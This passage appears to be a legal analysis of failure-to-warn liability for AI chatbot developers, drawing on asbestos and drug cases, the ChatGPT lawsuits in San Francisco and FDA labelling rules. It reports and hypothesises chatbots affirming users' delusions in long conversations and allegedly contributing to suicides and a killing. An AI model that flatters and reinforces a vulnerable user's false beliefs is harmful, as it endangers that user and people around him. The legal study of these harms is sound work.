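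### Known and knowable risks

California's rule comes from the state supreme court's decision in *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp.* (1991). Carl Anderson worked as an electrician at a naval shipyard from 1941 to 1976, near people installing and removing asbestos insulation. He sued the manufacturers over his lung disease. They wanted to prove that even leading scientists could not have known the insulation was dangerous at the concentrations involved. Anderson replied that the manufacturers' knowledge was irrelevant, because strict liability concerns the product and not the maker's conduct.

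The court sided with the manufacturers on this point. Justice Edward Panelli wrote, "How can one warn of something that is unknowable?" A plaintiff in California must therefore prove that the risk was known, or knowable from the best scientific knowledge available when the maker sold the product. A Florida appeal court adopted the same test in *Ferayorni v. Hyundai Motor Co.* (1998).

The claim still differs from negligence. Suppose a developer concludes from its own tests that its chatbot does not encourage delusions, but outside researchers have established that it does. A jury might find that the developer acted reasonably in trusting its own results, which would defeat a negligence claim. Under *Anderson*, the developer would still be liable if the lack of a warning made the product unsafe and caused the injury. Justice Stanley Mosk, who wrote separately, thought this difference would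 seldom matter, since both claims fail unless the maker knew of the risk or should have known.

A maker can owe a warning about a risk even if it does not understand the cause. An asbestos company could have told workers that the dust caused lung disease without knowing how the fibres did it. A developer can likewise report that its model becomes more agreeable over a long conversation, even if it can't explain why.

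It is hard to say when a risk became knowable. In August 2023 the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested in the journal *Schizophrenia Bulletin* that chatbots might produce delusions in people prone to psychosis. This was a hypothesis, so his article probably did not make the risk knowable in the legal sense that year. A plaintiff could better use it as evidence that a careful developer should have started testing for the risk.

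### New Jersey's dispute over unknowable risks

New Jersey's Supreme Court had earlier taken a much stricter view. In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp.* (1982), workers with asbestos diseases sued several manufacturers, which argued that nobody had known of the danger in time. The court disallowed that defence. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Prods. Corp* (1982), the court treated the companies as if they had known of the hazard, regardless of what science had established at the time.

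The court reasoned that what an industry knows depends partly on how much it spends on safety research, so a company that has to pay for undiscovered hazards has a reason to look for them. This reasoning applies well to AI. The court also wanted to spare juries a long argument about what scientists could have discovered decades earlier. Critics replied that the court had made manufacturers responsible for not warning of hazards they could not have known about.

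The New Jersey Supreme Court retreated two years later, in *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984). Carol Ann Feldman had grey teeth because her father, a doctor, had treated her childhood infections with a tetracycline antibiotic between 1960 and 1963. She said the drug was Declomycin, made by Lederle. The company said it had not known of the side effect when it sold the drug, and the jury found in its favour.

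All seven justices ordered a new trial. They held that a drug maker must warn of dangers it knew or should have known about from information it could reasonably obtain. Researchers had been publishing on tetracycline in growing bones and teeth since 1956. In November 1962, Lederle proposed to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that all its tetracyclines carry a warning about discoloured teeth. The agency told the company to leave out Declomycin for lack of clinical evidence, and Lederle added the warning to that drug only in December 1963. The justices thought the company could have warned doctors without waiting.

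The court confined *Beshada* to its own circumstances without overruling it. It also required manufacturers to prove that they could not have known of the danger, reasoning that they are the experts and often do the testing themselves. New Jersey Courts' model jury charge on design defects puts the same burden on the defendant.

| Authority | Must the maker warn of an unknowable risk? | Who has to prove what was knowable? |
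|---|---|---|
| *Beshada* (New Jersey, 1982) | In effect, yes | Nobody, because it is irrelevant |
| *Feldman* (New Jersey, 1984) | No | The maker |
| *Anderson* (California, 1991) | No | The plaintiff |
| Comment m (Restatement, 1997) | No | The plaintiff |

The burden of proof could decide a case in which the developer's tests were too poor to show whether anyone could have found the risk. In New Jersey, the developer must prove that nobody could have found it, and a developer that has admitted inadequate measurement would struggle to do so. In California, the injured user must prove that the risk could have been found, and the lack of good tests would make that harder.

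### Whether "unknown risks" can be a warning

A notice that "This technology may have risks that nobody yet understands" gives users nothing to avoid, whereas they can act on a specific warning such as "In long conversations this chatbot may agree with false beliefs". In *Feldman*, the New Jersey court remarked that a warning of an unknowable danger "warns one of nothing". The court was explaining why makers should not be liable for failing to warn of such dangers, and no such notice was in dispute, but its remark also applies to a general notice like this one. In *Anderson*, the California court feared that makers would escape liability by printing "overly broad, and thus practically useless, warnings".

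A notice about unknown risks also gives the developer little protection in a failure-to-warn case. If nobody could have known of the risk that injured the user, the developer owed no warning. If the risk was knowable, the notice did not identify it. The user's lawyer might quote the notice to argue that the developer suspected a risk and should have investigated.

A warning that mentions the right danger can still be too vague. In *Spruill v. Boyle-Midway* (1962), a baby died after drinking furniture polish. The label had a prominent warning about fire and, lower down in small print, a note that the polish "may be harmful if swallowed, especially by children", though a teaspoonful could kill a child. A federal appeal court upheld the verdict against the makers because a jury could find that the note didn't convey how serious the danger was and wasn't placed where a parent would see it.

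An admission of ignorance can be useful if it is precise. "We have not tested this chatbot with people who have had psychosis" would let a person with that history, or her family, decide whether she should use it. Comment k of the older Restatement gives this idea some support. It protects sellers of some new or experimental drugs with no assurance of safety, if the drug's apparent benefits justify selling it and the seller gives a proper warning where one is needed. A court might accept a similar notice from an AI developer, but probably not if the developer could easily have run the missing test.

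### Who has to receive the warning

A warning has to reach the people at risk, in words they can follow, while they can still act on it. Amodei's essay on interpretability told its readers that developers do not understand their models, but that did not warn a teenager who opened a chatbot to do his homework.

A developer could argue that years of interviews and news stories have made the danger common knowledge. California's jury instruction helps the developer because it requires the plaintiff to show that ordinary consumers would not have recognised the risk. The argument is fairly strong for facts that chatbots make up, which most users have probably encountered, but weak for safeguards that deteriorate during a long conversation. A user who has seen a chatbot handle a worrying message well has no reason to expect it to handle the same message badly three weeks later.

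AI developers sometimes reach users through another company. A developer in this position is more like a supplier of raw materials than a drug maker. Drug makers can usually satisfy their duty by warning the prescribing doctor, but chatbots are not prescribed. Under *Webb v. Special Electric Co.* (2016), a California supplier can rely on a business customer to pass on a warning only if that reliance is reasonable. A developer that licenses its model to the maker of a companion app would need some reason to believe that the app's users will see the warning.

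A warning shown to a chatbot's user may not reach other people whom the user could harm. Fortune (2025) reported on a lawsuit by the heirs of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old Connecticut woman whose son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself. They allege that ChatGPT intensified his "paranoid delusions" and helped direct them at her. A warning could have helped Adams only if it had changed what her son did or had reached her some other way.

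### Three notices for one conversation

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his neighbours are signalling to each other about him with their porch lights. At first the chatbot suggests ordinary explanations and asks how he has been sleeping. He returns to the same conversation every night for three weeks. After about 300 messages, the chatbot agrees that the pattern can't be a coincidence and offers to help him keep a log. He stops sleeping, breaks into a neighbour's garage to find the controls, and is badly hurt. People have brought claims over similar delusions. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a man with bipolar disorder who alleges that ChatGPT drove him deeper into his delusions.

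The developer could have shown him any of these notices. The figures in the last one are invented.

| Notice | Content | Placement | Likely effect on this user |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This model can make mistakes. Check important information." | A general risk of error | Under the text box, all the time | Very little: he has stopped noticing it, and he checks his theory by asking the chatbot |
| "Our safeguards may weaken in long conversations, for reasons we do not fully understand. Consider starting a new one." | A specific risk, its trigger and something to do | Inside the conversation, after perhaps 50 messages | Some, if he sees it before he is convinced |
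| "In our tests, this model agreed with a user's delusion in 1% of short conversations and 12% of those over 200 messages." | The same risk, with its size | Inside the conversation, and in a guide for families and doctors | Uncertain for him; greater for a relative or doctor |

A jury could easily find the notice about mistakes inadequate, because "mistakes" suggests a wrong date or an arithmetic error. Few people would take it to mean that the chatbot might start to affirm their fears.

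The notice about long conversations is a much better warning, even though it includes the words "for reasons we do not fully understand." Those words add little, and the useful parts are the trigger and the advice. OpenAI published something close to this notice in a blog post in August 2025, on the day the parents of Adam Raine sued over his suicide, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* noted. The company acknowledged in the post that its safeguards were less reliable in long interactions and that parts of the model's safety training could degrade. But a user in the middle of such a conversation would have had to look for the post. OpenAI began showing reminders to take a break during long sessions that same month, so it was able to put a notice where the user would see it.

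The notice with rates requires measurement but no interpretability. If the developer ran 400 simulated conversations of each length and the model failed in 48 of the long ones, the estimate would be 12 per cent, with a margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.12 × 0.88 / 400) ≈ 0.03

or about 3 percentage points. The margin covers only chance variation, and simulated users may behave differently from real ones. Developers do have data of this kind. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and it published test results for long conversations. An average rate could still mislead the man with the porch lights, whose own risk may be far higher.

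By the time the danger is greatest, the user may believe that these notices are part of a plot. The developer should therefore warn the user early and not rely on the warning alone.

### Error notices and *Walters v. OpenAI*

Notices about errors have helped OpenAI in one case. In 2023 the editor of a gun website asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit. ChatGPT invented a version in which Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzlement. The editor soon found that this was false and never published it. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia.

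OpenAI pointed to its terms of use, which described ChatGPT as "not fully reliable" and advised care, "particularly in high-stakes contexts" (Ballard Spahr, 2024). The court still declined to dismiss the case in January 2024. On 19 May 2025, Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial (Bar and Bench, *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response*, 2025). She held that a reasonable reader in the editor's position would not have taken the output as fact, given the notices and ChatGPT's statements during the exchange that it could not open the document. The notices were only part of the reason Walters lost, because she also found that he had not shown fault on OpenAI's part or any damages he could recover.

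The ruling is a poor guide to cases of physical injury. Defamation requires a statement that readers would reasonably understand as fact, so a notice that casts doubt on the statement bears directly on whether the claim can succeed. A chatbot's encouragement can injure a person who takes none of it as a statement of fact. The editor was also a sceptical professional who checked one answer, whereas the man with the porch lights had spent three weeks coming to trust the chatbot.

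Under Section 18 of the 1997 Restatement, sellers of new products that injure people cannot use a disclaimer or waiver to defeat an otherwise valid claim. In those cases, a developer cannot defeat the claim by arguing that users accepted the risk when they agreed to its terms, so the notice matters only if it worked as a warning.

### Why a warning does not replace a safer design

The older Restatement let a seller assume that people would read and heed a warning, and treated a product as not defective if it was safe when used as the warning directed. The 1997 version abandoned that approach. Under its comment l, a maker that can reasonably design a risk out of the product must do so rather than only warn about it, because some users will not see the warning, will be distracted, or will be unwilling to follow it.

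The Texas Supreme Court applied this rule in *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998). A mechanic tried to fit a 16-inch tyre on a 16.5-inch wheel, and the tyre exploded. A label on the tyre warned against this and showed a worker being thrown into the air. The court still upheld the finding of a design defect, because the manufacturer could have given the tyre a stronger rim, as its competitors did.

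A chatbot user will often be less able to follow a warning than that mechanic was. If a filter would stop nine out of ten replies that affirm a delusion, at a reasonable cost, the developer cannot omit it and rely on a warning instead. This holds even if the developer admits that it does not fully control the model, because a filter works without fixing the model. A warning is the main protection only against the risk that remains after the developer has taken such steps.

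### The warning claims against OpenAI in San Francisco

Matthew and Maria Raine are suing OpenAI and Altman over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, in April 2025. MLex's *California litigation over chatbot safety* lists failure to warn among their claims, under both strict liability and negligence.

As evidence of what OpenAI knew, the parents' *First Amended Complaint* alleges that the company's automated system flagged 377 of the messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 per cent confidence. If this is true, OpenAI would struggle to argue that such conversations were unforeseeable, because it had built a system to detect them. The figures are weaker evidence that any employee knew about Adam. The complaint also alleges that the system gave his final image a risk score of zero.

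The same *First Amended Complaint* cites OpenAI's admission that it had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes as they keep talking to it. The admission concerned the April 2025 GPT-4o update, released two weeks after Adam died. The admission is therefore as weak here as in Joshi's suit over the Florida State shooting, unless discovery turns up earlier documents showing the same concern.

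OpenAI answered the suit in November 2025. It denied causing the death and argued that Adam had broken its terms, which barred minors from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and barred anyone from using it for self-harm. It also relied on a term under which users agree to use the service at their own risk. The misuse argument faces an obvious difficulty in California, where a maker must warn about misuse it could reasonably foresee. The ban on using ChatGPT for self-harm suggests that OpenAI expected some users to try.

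Other families have made the same kind of claim. The petition to coordinate the first eight California cases, attached to the order in San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), stated that all eight alleged a failure to warn. OpenAI supported coordination, while the Raines and First County Bank, which represents Suzanne Adams's estate, opposed it. On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy granted the petition for twelve cases as Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431. He also paused the cases until a coordination judge could take over, which stopped any further argument over whether the complaints were legally sufficient.

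By 1 December the proceeding had grown to 33 suits before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, not a product. If Schulman agrees, the families would lose their strict liability claims for failure to warn but could still argue that OpenAI negligently failed to warn them. No ruling on the merits of the warning claims had been reported by early December.

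### Whether the user would have heeded a warning

A plaintiff must also show that an adequate warning would have made a difference. One of the newest plaintiffs in San Francisco is Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son, Mathias, killed himself in April 2026. "If my son knew that there was a risk, he wouldn't have touched it," he told reporters. A jury may sympathise, but Habib is guessing what his son would have done. He could testify with more authority that he himself would have kept Mathias off ChatGPT if OpenAI had warned parents.

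Several things have to go right before a warning prevents an injury. The user must notice it, understand it and act on it, and acting on it must then prevent the harm. If each step has an 80 per cent chance of success, given that the earlier ones succeeded, the chance that the warning would have worked is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41

which is less than the usual standard of more likely than not. Juries do not multiply like this, but the sum shows how a plaintiff can lose even when every step is likely.

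Some states help plaintiffs by presuming that a user would have read and heeded an adequate warning. New Jersey's Supreme Court adopted such a presumption in *Coffman v. Keene Corp.* (1993), another asbestos case, and the defendant can rebut it with evidence. In the example, presuming that the user would have noticed and acted on the warning leaves two uncertain steps and raises the chance to 64 per cent. California's Supreme Court has not adopted the presumption, so the families in San Francisco will probably need evidence about each user.

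OpenAI could argue that if ChatGPT urged Adam Raine more than 100 times to seek help, as the company says, and he did not, a notice might have had no effect either. His parents could reasonably reply that being told to call a crisis line is different from being told that the chatbot itself may be making things worse, and that nobody told them anything.

### Warnings after release

The duty does not end when the maker sells the product. Under section 10 of the 1997 Restatement, a seller must warn later if a reasonable person would, which depends on four conditions:

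- The seller knows, or should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm.
- It can identify the people who need the warning, and they are probably unaware of the risk.
- It can get the warning to them, and they can act on it.
- The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

A tractor company may not know who owns a machine it sold 20 years ago. The developer of a hosted chatbot can message every user within a day, so it usually can't rely on the second and third conditions to avoid a duty to warn. A developer that lets people download its model is more like the tractor company, because it may not know who is running the copies.

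Complaints can trigger the duty to warn before anyone has proved that the product caused the harm. In *Feldman*, the court said a maker would have to warn if a substantial number of doctors or consumers had complained of a side effect. Lederle, the defendant, received complaints from eight doctors in 1963. OpenAI has received many more. Two of the suits that Tech Justice Law (2026) announced in October allege that ChatGPT induced psychosis. Bernard and Hendrix reported that the eight state attorneys general who sued that month listed encouraging delusions among their examples of harm.

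However, the number of complaints is weak evidence of causation. *International Incidence of Psychotic Disorders, 2002–17* (Hannah Jongsma and colleagues, 2019) found about 27 new cases a year for every 100,000 people. According to the families' petition, ChatGPT had over 700 million weekly users in August 2025. At that incidence, very roughly 190,000 of them would develop a psychotic disorder each year even if chatbots had no effect, and some would have talked to ChatGPT about their beliefs. Transcripts in which the chatbot affirms a delusion, and tests that reproduce the behaviour, are much better evidence of a risk than a count of lawsuits.

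On the day Adam Raine died, Altman told a TED audience that OpenAI learns to build safe systems through an "iterative process of deploying them to the world" and getting feedback while the stakes are relatively low. A company that relies on its users to reveal risks has a particularly strong reason to tell them what it finds. What it learns after a person starts using the product also matters. The *Feldman* court faulted the trial judge for asking only what Lederle knew in 1960, when the girl first took the drug, although she kept taking it until the end of 1963. By the same reasoning, a court would ask what a developer knew on each day that a user continued the conversation. OpenAI published its post about long conversations four months after Adam Raine died and about eight months before Mathias Habib did, so it would find it harder to tell Habib's father that it had not known about the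 risk.

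## How drug makers disclose what they do not know

Drug companies sell many products whose effects they can measure but not explain, and US law requires them to disclose this. Section 201.57 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2017) requires the label of a newer prescription drug to summarise how the drug works in the body. If nobody knows, the label "must contain a statement about the lack of information". A similar rule in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the regulations, covers older drugs.

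### What the labels admit

A lithium label that the FDA approved in 2018 meets this requirement in one sentence: "The mechanism of action of lithium as a mood stabilizing agent is unknown." Another maker's lithium label, which NDCList's *FDA Label for Lithium Carbonate* still displayed in December 2025, states that lithium changes how sodium moves in nerve and muscle cells, but that "the specific biochemical mechanism of lithium action in mania is unknown". The FDA's 2021 label for injected acetaminophen, the painkiller called paracetamol in Europe, states that the drug's precise mechanism "is not established but is thought to primarily involve central actions", meaning actions in the brain and spinal cord.

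Estimates of how many drugs work in ways that are not understood depend on the definition. In *Identifying Mechanism-of-Action Targets for Drugs and Probes* (2012), Elisabet Gregori-Puigjané and colleagues estimated that about 7 per cent of approved drugs had no known primary target, the molecule a drug acts on, and that up to 18 per cent lacked a well-defined mechanism. In *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA* (2025), Lau and Seifert classed 49 of the 583 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2013 to 2023, or about 8 per cent, as having an unclear mechanism. For the European Medicines Agency (EMA), the figure was 12 of 424. They suggest that the FDA accepts more uncertainty. But the FDA alone had approved 32 of the 49, and companies do not always apply to both agencies, so the gap may partly reflect where they applied.

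The rules also require a label to state when there are no human data on use in pregnancy, whether anyone has run long-term cancer studies in animals, and whether the trials included enough people over 65 to show if they respond differently. The acetaminophen label discloses that the drug's effectiveness against pain in children under two "has not been established", and describes a trial in 198 such children that found no benefit. A company cannot omit one of these headings because the answer is embarrassing. AI developers also publish long reports on their models, but they choose what to include, as Amodei conceded.

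When a drug company lists the patients who should never take a drug, it must include only "known hazards and not theoretical possibilities". Section 201.56, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, also bars labels from being promotional in tone. The FDA's *Requirements on content and format of labeling for human prescription drug* (2006) explains that the company drafts the text and the FDA approves it after analysing the whole application. Readers therefore have less reason to suspect a sales pitch than when an AI executive warns about his own product.

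### Why doctors accept an unexplained drug

The FDA does not require a company to know how its drug works. *Computational analyses of mechanism of action (MoA)* gives the example of metformin, a diabetes drug that entered clinical trials in the 1980s and whose workings are still unclear. The agency requires evidence of the drug's effects on people, which companies collect in stages. According to the law firm Hollingsworth LLP (2020), a company does laboratory and animal research before asking the FDA for permission to test the drug on people. It then generally runs three phases of trials, starting with a small number of healthy volunteers to find the right dose and moving on to larger groups of patients. If the drug proves dangerous during the trials, relatively few people will have taken it. An AI developer can also test its model in stages, but may then release it to millions of people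 in a day.

Trials can measure a side effect that nobody can explain. The lithium label reports an eight-week trial in 81 children and teenagers with bipolar disorder, in which 32 per cent of the 53 patients on lithium developed a tremor, compared with 7 per cent of the 28 on placebo. The difference is 25 percentage points, with a margin of error of roughly

1.96 × √(0.32 × 0.68 / 53 + 0.07 × 0.93 / 28) ≈ 0.16

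or 16 points either way. That is imprecise, but a doctor can tell a family that tremor is a common effect of the drug. The label also gives the concentration in the blood at which lithium becomes toxic, 1.5 milliequivalents per litre. Since this is close to the concentration that treats the illness, doctors monitor patients' blood.

Scientists understand the main danger of acetaminophen better than they understand how it relieves pain. The liver turns part of each dose into a reactive substance called NAPQI, which the body neutralises at normal doses. An overdose uses up the compound that neutralises NAPQI, which then damages the liver. Doctors can restore that compound with an antidote. It is much easier to tolerate not knowing why a drug relieves pain when its makers know how it can kill. AI developers often cannot explain why their systems give either useful or harmful answers.

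A plausible mechanism does not show that a drug helps patients either. Aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, clears clumps of a protein called amyloid from the brain, but its maker, Biogen, stopped both large trials early because they seemed unlikely to show that patients benefited. Lau and Seifert recount that the FDA nevertheless approved the drug in 2021, accepting the loss of amyloid as a stand-in for clinical benefit, while the EMA rejected it because the link to patients' symptoms was unproven and because of safety concerns. Biogen later withdrew it from the market. Similarly, an AI developer that could identify the features behind an answer would still have to show that users were safe.

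The FDA also approves each drug for particular uses. For most drugs, the company must support each use on the label with "adequate and well-controlled studies". Doctors may prescribe the drug for other conditions on their own judgement, and the FDA can require a warning if a common unapproved use is risky.

### What companies learn after approval

Even large trials miss rare side effects. The label for injectable acetaminophen draws on trials in which 1,020 adults received the drug. By the 3/*n* rule, a reaction that none of them had could affect about 1 patient in 340. If a million people received the drug, nearly 3,000 could have that reaction.

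Companies therefore have to keep collecting evidence. Under FDA rules, a manufacturer that learns of a serious reaction not already on the label must report it within 15 days, whether or not it thinks the drug was responsible. American doctors and patients can report reactions voluntarily, and most labels give a phone number to call. Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2006) and found a median under-reporting rate of 94 per cent. The lithium label warns that such reports come from "a population of uncertain size", so they often cannot show how common a reaction is or whether the drug caused it.

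Under the regulation, the company must nevertheless add a warning about a significant hazard "as soon as there is reasonable evidence of a causal association", even if causation has not been "definitely established". This threshold is low and imprecise. Critics writing for INHN, a network for the history of psychiatric drugs, complain that no regulator has defined or quantified "reasonable evidence".

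A low threshold can also mislead people. On 22 September 2025 the FDA warned that taking acetaminophen during pregnancy may be associated with autism and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder in children. PeaceHealth's *Acetaminophen Injection* repeats the warning but notes that no evidence has shown that the drug causes these conditions. A Swedish study of about 2.5 million children (Ahlqvist et al., 2024) had found no increased risk when it compared siblings. A pregnant woman who reads the warning might leave a high fever untreated, which has its own risks.

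Serious problems often emerge after approval. In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017), Nicholas Downing and colleagues followed the 222 new drugs and biological products that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Over a median of 11.7 years, 71 of them, or 32 per cent, had at least one new safety event. The 123 events comprised 3 withdrawals, 61 boxed warnings (the FDA's most prominent kind) and 59 safety communications. The median time to a drug's first event was 4.2 years. These figures show that even a demanding approval process leaves much undiscovered. They do not mean that a third of new drugs were unsafe, since nearly all stayed on the market.

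Meera Dhodapkar and colleagues (2022) studied 603 possible safety problems that the FDA found in its database of reports between 2008 and 2019. Most of those that the agency had finished investigating led to action, usually a change to the label. But in a closer look at the cases from 2014 and 2015, the researchers found that published studies supported only about a third of the actions, so the FDA was often acting on suspicion, which is how its rules are meant to work.

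Plaintiffs can use the reports in court. Law Journal Newsletters (2013) describes *Mahaney v. Novartis* (2011), in which a federal court in Kentucky refused to exclude reports linking two cancer drugs to bone death in the jaw. The judge acknowledged the reports' "tenuous role" in proving causation. Many reports together are better evidence that the company had notice of a problem than that its drugs caused it.

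### The black triangle

Since 2013, the leaflets of some medicines in the European Union have carried an inverted black triangle and a sentence explaining that the medicine is under additional monitoring. The mark means that regulators have less experience with the medicine and particularly want reports of side effects, not that the medicine is dangerous. It covers new active substances, new biological medicines, and products that regulators approved on limited data or on condition that the company runs further safety studies. It normally stays for five years.

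Justina Januskiene and colleagues (2021) reported on an EMA survey with 2,918 responses from patients, health professionals and others across Europe. Only about half of respondents had seen the symbol before, and many misunderstood it. Actual awareness may be lower, because people who volunteer for a survey about reporting side effects probably know more than the average patient.

Andrej Segec and colleagues (2021) compared reports in the EU's database before and after medicines received the triangle, and found little evidence that it increased reporting either. An "experimental" badge on a chatbot might be just as easy to ignore. Brief explanations may work better than a symbol, since an American randomised trial found that explaining a drug's uncertainties in a few words changed which drug people chose.

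### Liability for drugs that nobody can make safe

Strict liability could make a company pay whenever a useful drug had a serious side effect. Comment k to section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts makes an exception for products that nobody yet knows how to make safe. Its main example is the early rabies vaccine, which sometimes caused severe injuries but protected people from a disease that was almost always fatal. Such a product is not defective if the maker prepares it properly and gives a proper warning.

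The comment also covers many new or experimental drugs, whose safety nobody can yet assure because doctors have had too little time and experience with them. This is the closest American product law comes to letting a company admit that it does not fully know how safe a product is and still sell it. However, the company needs some favourable evidence as well as a warning, and it can still be liable for negligence.

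Courts disagree about which drugs are exempt from strict liability for their design. In *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988), a case about the pregnancy drug DES, the California Supreme Court exempted all prescription drugs, partly because it feared that companies would otherwise develop fewer drugs and charge more for them. Many other courts decide drug by drug.

Comment k refers to "products", so an AI developer could try to rely on it. The developer could argue that nobody knows how to build a language model that never makes a dangerous statement, and that the benefits of language models justify selling them anyway. This argument has some force for errors that every model makes. It fails for harm that a filter or an age check would have prevented at reasonable cost, because that risk was avoidable. The developer would also need evidence that the benefits outweigh the danger for the kind of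 user who was hurt. That would be harder to show for a lonely teenager using a companion chatbot than for a rabies patient, who could not survive without the vaccine.

### Warnings that go through the doctor

Lawyers call the doctor who receives a drug company's warnings the learned intermediary. The doctor knows the patient, can weigh a technical warning, and decides whether to prescribe the drug. A sentence such as "the mechanism of action is unknown" therefore reaches someone trained to judge how much it matters.

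Courts have made exceptions when no doctor plays that role. In *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1974), a baby contracted polio after a nurse at a public clinic in Texas gave her an oral vaccine. No doctor had assessed her, and the company had not made sure that anyone warned her parents. A federal appeals court upheld a verdict for the family. In *Perez v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1999), New Jersey's Supreme Court held that a company that advertises a prescription drug directly to consumers cannot rely on the doctor alone to warn them.

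A chatbot company is much closer to these exceptions than to the rule, since it advertises to the public and nobody assesses users before their first conversation. By contrast, a hospital that licenses a diagnostic model has doctors who can read a technical report, check the model's advice against the patient's condition, and reject that advice.

### Whether federal approval displaces state claims

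Diana Levine, a professional musician, went to a Vermont clinic in 2000 with a migraine. A clinician injected Phenergan, Wyeth's anti-nausea drug, by a quick method called IV push. The drug entered an artery and caused gangrene, and Levine lost her hand and then her forearm. The label warned of gangrene but did not include an instruction to use a slower drip instead. Wyeth argued that the FDA had approved the label, so a state jury could not find it inadequate.

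The US Supreme Court rejected that argument in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). The company remains responsible for its label at all times, and FDA rules let it strengthen a warning before the agency approves the change. Wyeth could have escaped liability only with "clear evidence" that the FDA would have rejected a stronger warning. Justice John Paul Stevens reasoned that manufacturers have "superior access to information about their drugs", especially as new risks emerge after approval.

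The Supreme Court explained what counts as clear evidence in *Merck Sharp & Dohme v. Albrecht* (2019). More than 500 patients said that Merck had not warned them that its osteoporosis drug, Fosamax, could cause unusual fractures of the thigh bone. Merck replied that it had proposed a warning about stress fractures in 2008 and that the FDA had rejected it. The Court held that a company must show that it fully informed the FDA of the reasons for the warning, and that the FDA then told the company it would not approve adding the warning to the label. A judge, not a jury, decides whether the company has shown this. A company that tells the regulator only part of what it knows therefore risks losing this defence.

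Congress chose a different rule for high-risk medical devices. If a device has gone through the FDA's full approval process, a federal statute blocks most state claims about its safety, as the Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008). AI developers have no comparable federal approval to rely on. If Congress created one, it would have to decide whether approval should bar injured users' claims, as it often does for devices, or allow them, as it usually does for brand-name drugs. Developers would have a strong reason to lobby for the device rule.

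### How AI models differ from drugs

| Feature | Prescription drug | General-purpose AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Dose | Trials measure effects at known doses | No agreed unit; the length of a conversation is a rough substitute |
| Stable product | The same molecule for decades | New versions every few months; the developer can change filters and instructions overnight |
| Defined use | The label lists approved uses | Users can try almost any task |
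| Trial evidence | Controlled trials in patients | Mostly benchmarks, simulated users and attempts to provoke failures |
| Intermediary | A prescribing doctor | Usually none |
| Regulator | The FDA must approve the drug before sale | No general approval before sale in the United States or the EU |
| Reporting duty | Serious, unexpected reactions within 15 days | Partial, and mostly for the largest developers |

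The hardest difference to overcome is probably that chatbots have no defined use. A trial of lithium can recruit people with bipolar disorder and measure whether they improve, but no single trial can represent the people who use a chatbot for tax advice, company during a divorce and help with a school essay. A developer could still test one use at a time, starting with those where a bad answer can injure someone.

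The lack of stability is only a limited obstacle to testing, because a developer can keep a dated version of its model unchanged and test that version. But the developer cannot assume that the results apply to the next version. If a new version comes out every four months and a safety study takes two years, the finished study will cover a model that is six versions old.

In one respect AI developers are much better placed than drug companies. Lithium's makers do not know how many people took the drug or what happened to most of them. The developer of a hosted chatbot knows how many conversations took place and, privacy rules permitting, can search them for signs of trouble. It can also run very large trials. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the rate of some harmful reply from p₁ to p₂, at the usual level of statistical significance, a researcher needs roughly this many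 users in each group:

n ≈ 7.84 × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)²

If a new safeguard cut the rate from 1 user in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, the developer would need a trial of about 47,000 users with the safeguard and 47,000 without it to detect the drop. Few drug trials are that large. A developer with hundreds of millions of chatbot users could enrol that many in a day, though the trial would need ethical review and a plan to help anyone who seemed to be in danger. An outsider could not run such a trial without the developer's cooperation.

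### The case for borrowing from drug law

In *A Products Liability Framework for AI* (2024), Catherine Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, argues that FDA regulation of medical products and lawsuits over them inform each other. Lawsuits reveal information about injuries that regulators can use to revise their rules. She also argues that AI that keeps changing after release should push the FDA to shift its emphasis from approval before sale to monitoring afterwards. Liability would remain especially important during the transition, when regulators know little and companies know much more.

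Her emphasis on monitoring fits what developers admit. If Amodei is right that nobody knows what a model can do until a million people have used it, approval alone would miss many of the dangers, as it does with drugs. Regulators would learn more by requiring developers to report what happens after release.

*Safe Before Sale* (2023), a report by Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, draws on the FDA's regulation of drugs and medical devices. It proposes that developers of the most capable models should have to satisfy a regulator at several points, including before release. The developer would have to show that the model is safe enough. At present, the burden of proof often falls on an injured user, who has far less information.

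A legislature could require drug-style labels for AI without creating an approval agency. Every developer would fill in the same headings: which groups of users it tested, how often the model failed, what it did not test, and which failures it cannot explain. Parents and hospitals could see from an empty heading that information was missing, which they might not notice in a voluntary report. Labeling seems the easiest part of drug regulation to defend for AI, because it costs little and does not depend on AI behaving like a chemical.

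### Objections to the comparison

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell are more sceptical about approval. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), they give several reasons why it suits frontier models poorly. The product is hard to define because other companies adapt a model and build on it, and many people share responsibility for the result. The possible harms are so uncertain that a regulator may not know what to test for. They leave open the option of approval later, but argue that governments should first learn from other kinds of regulation and from better testing methods.

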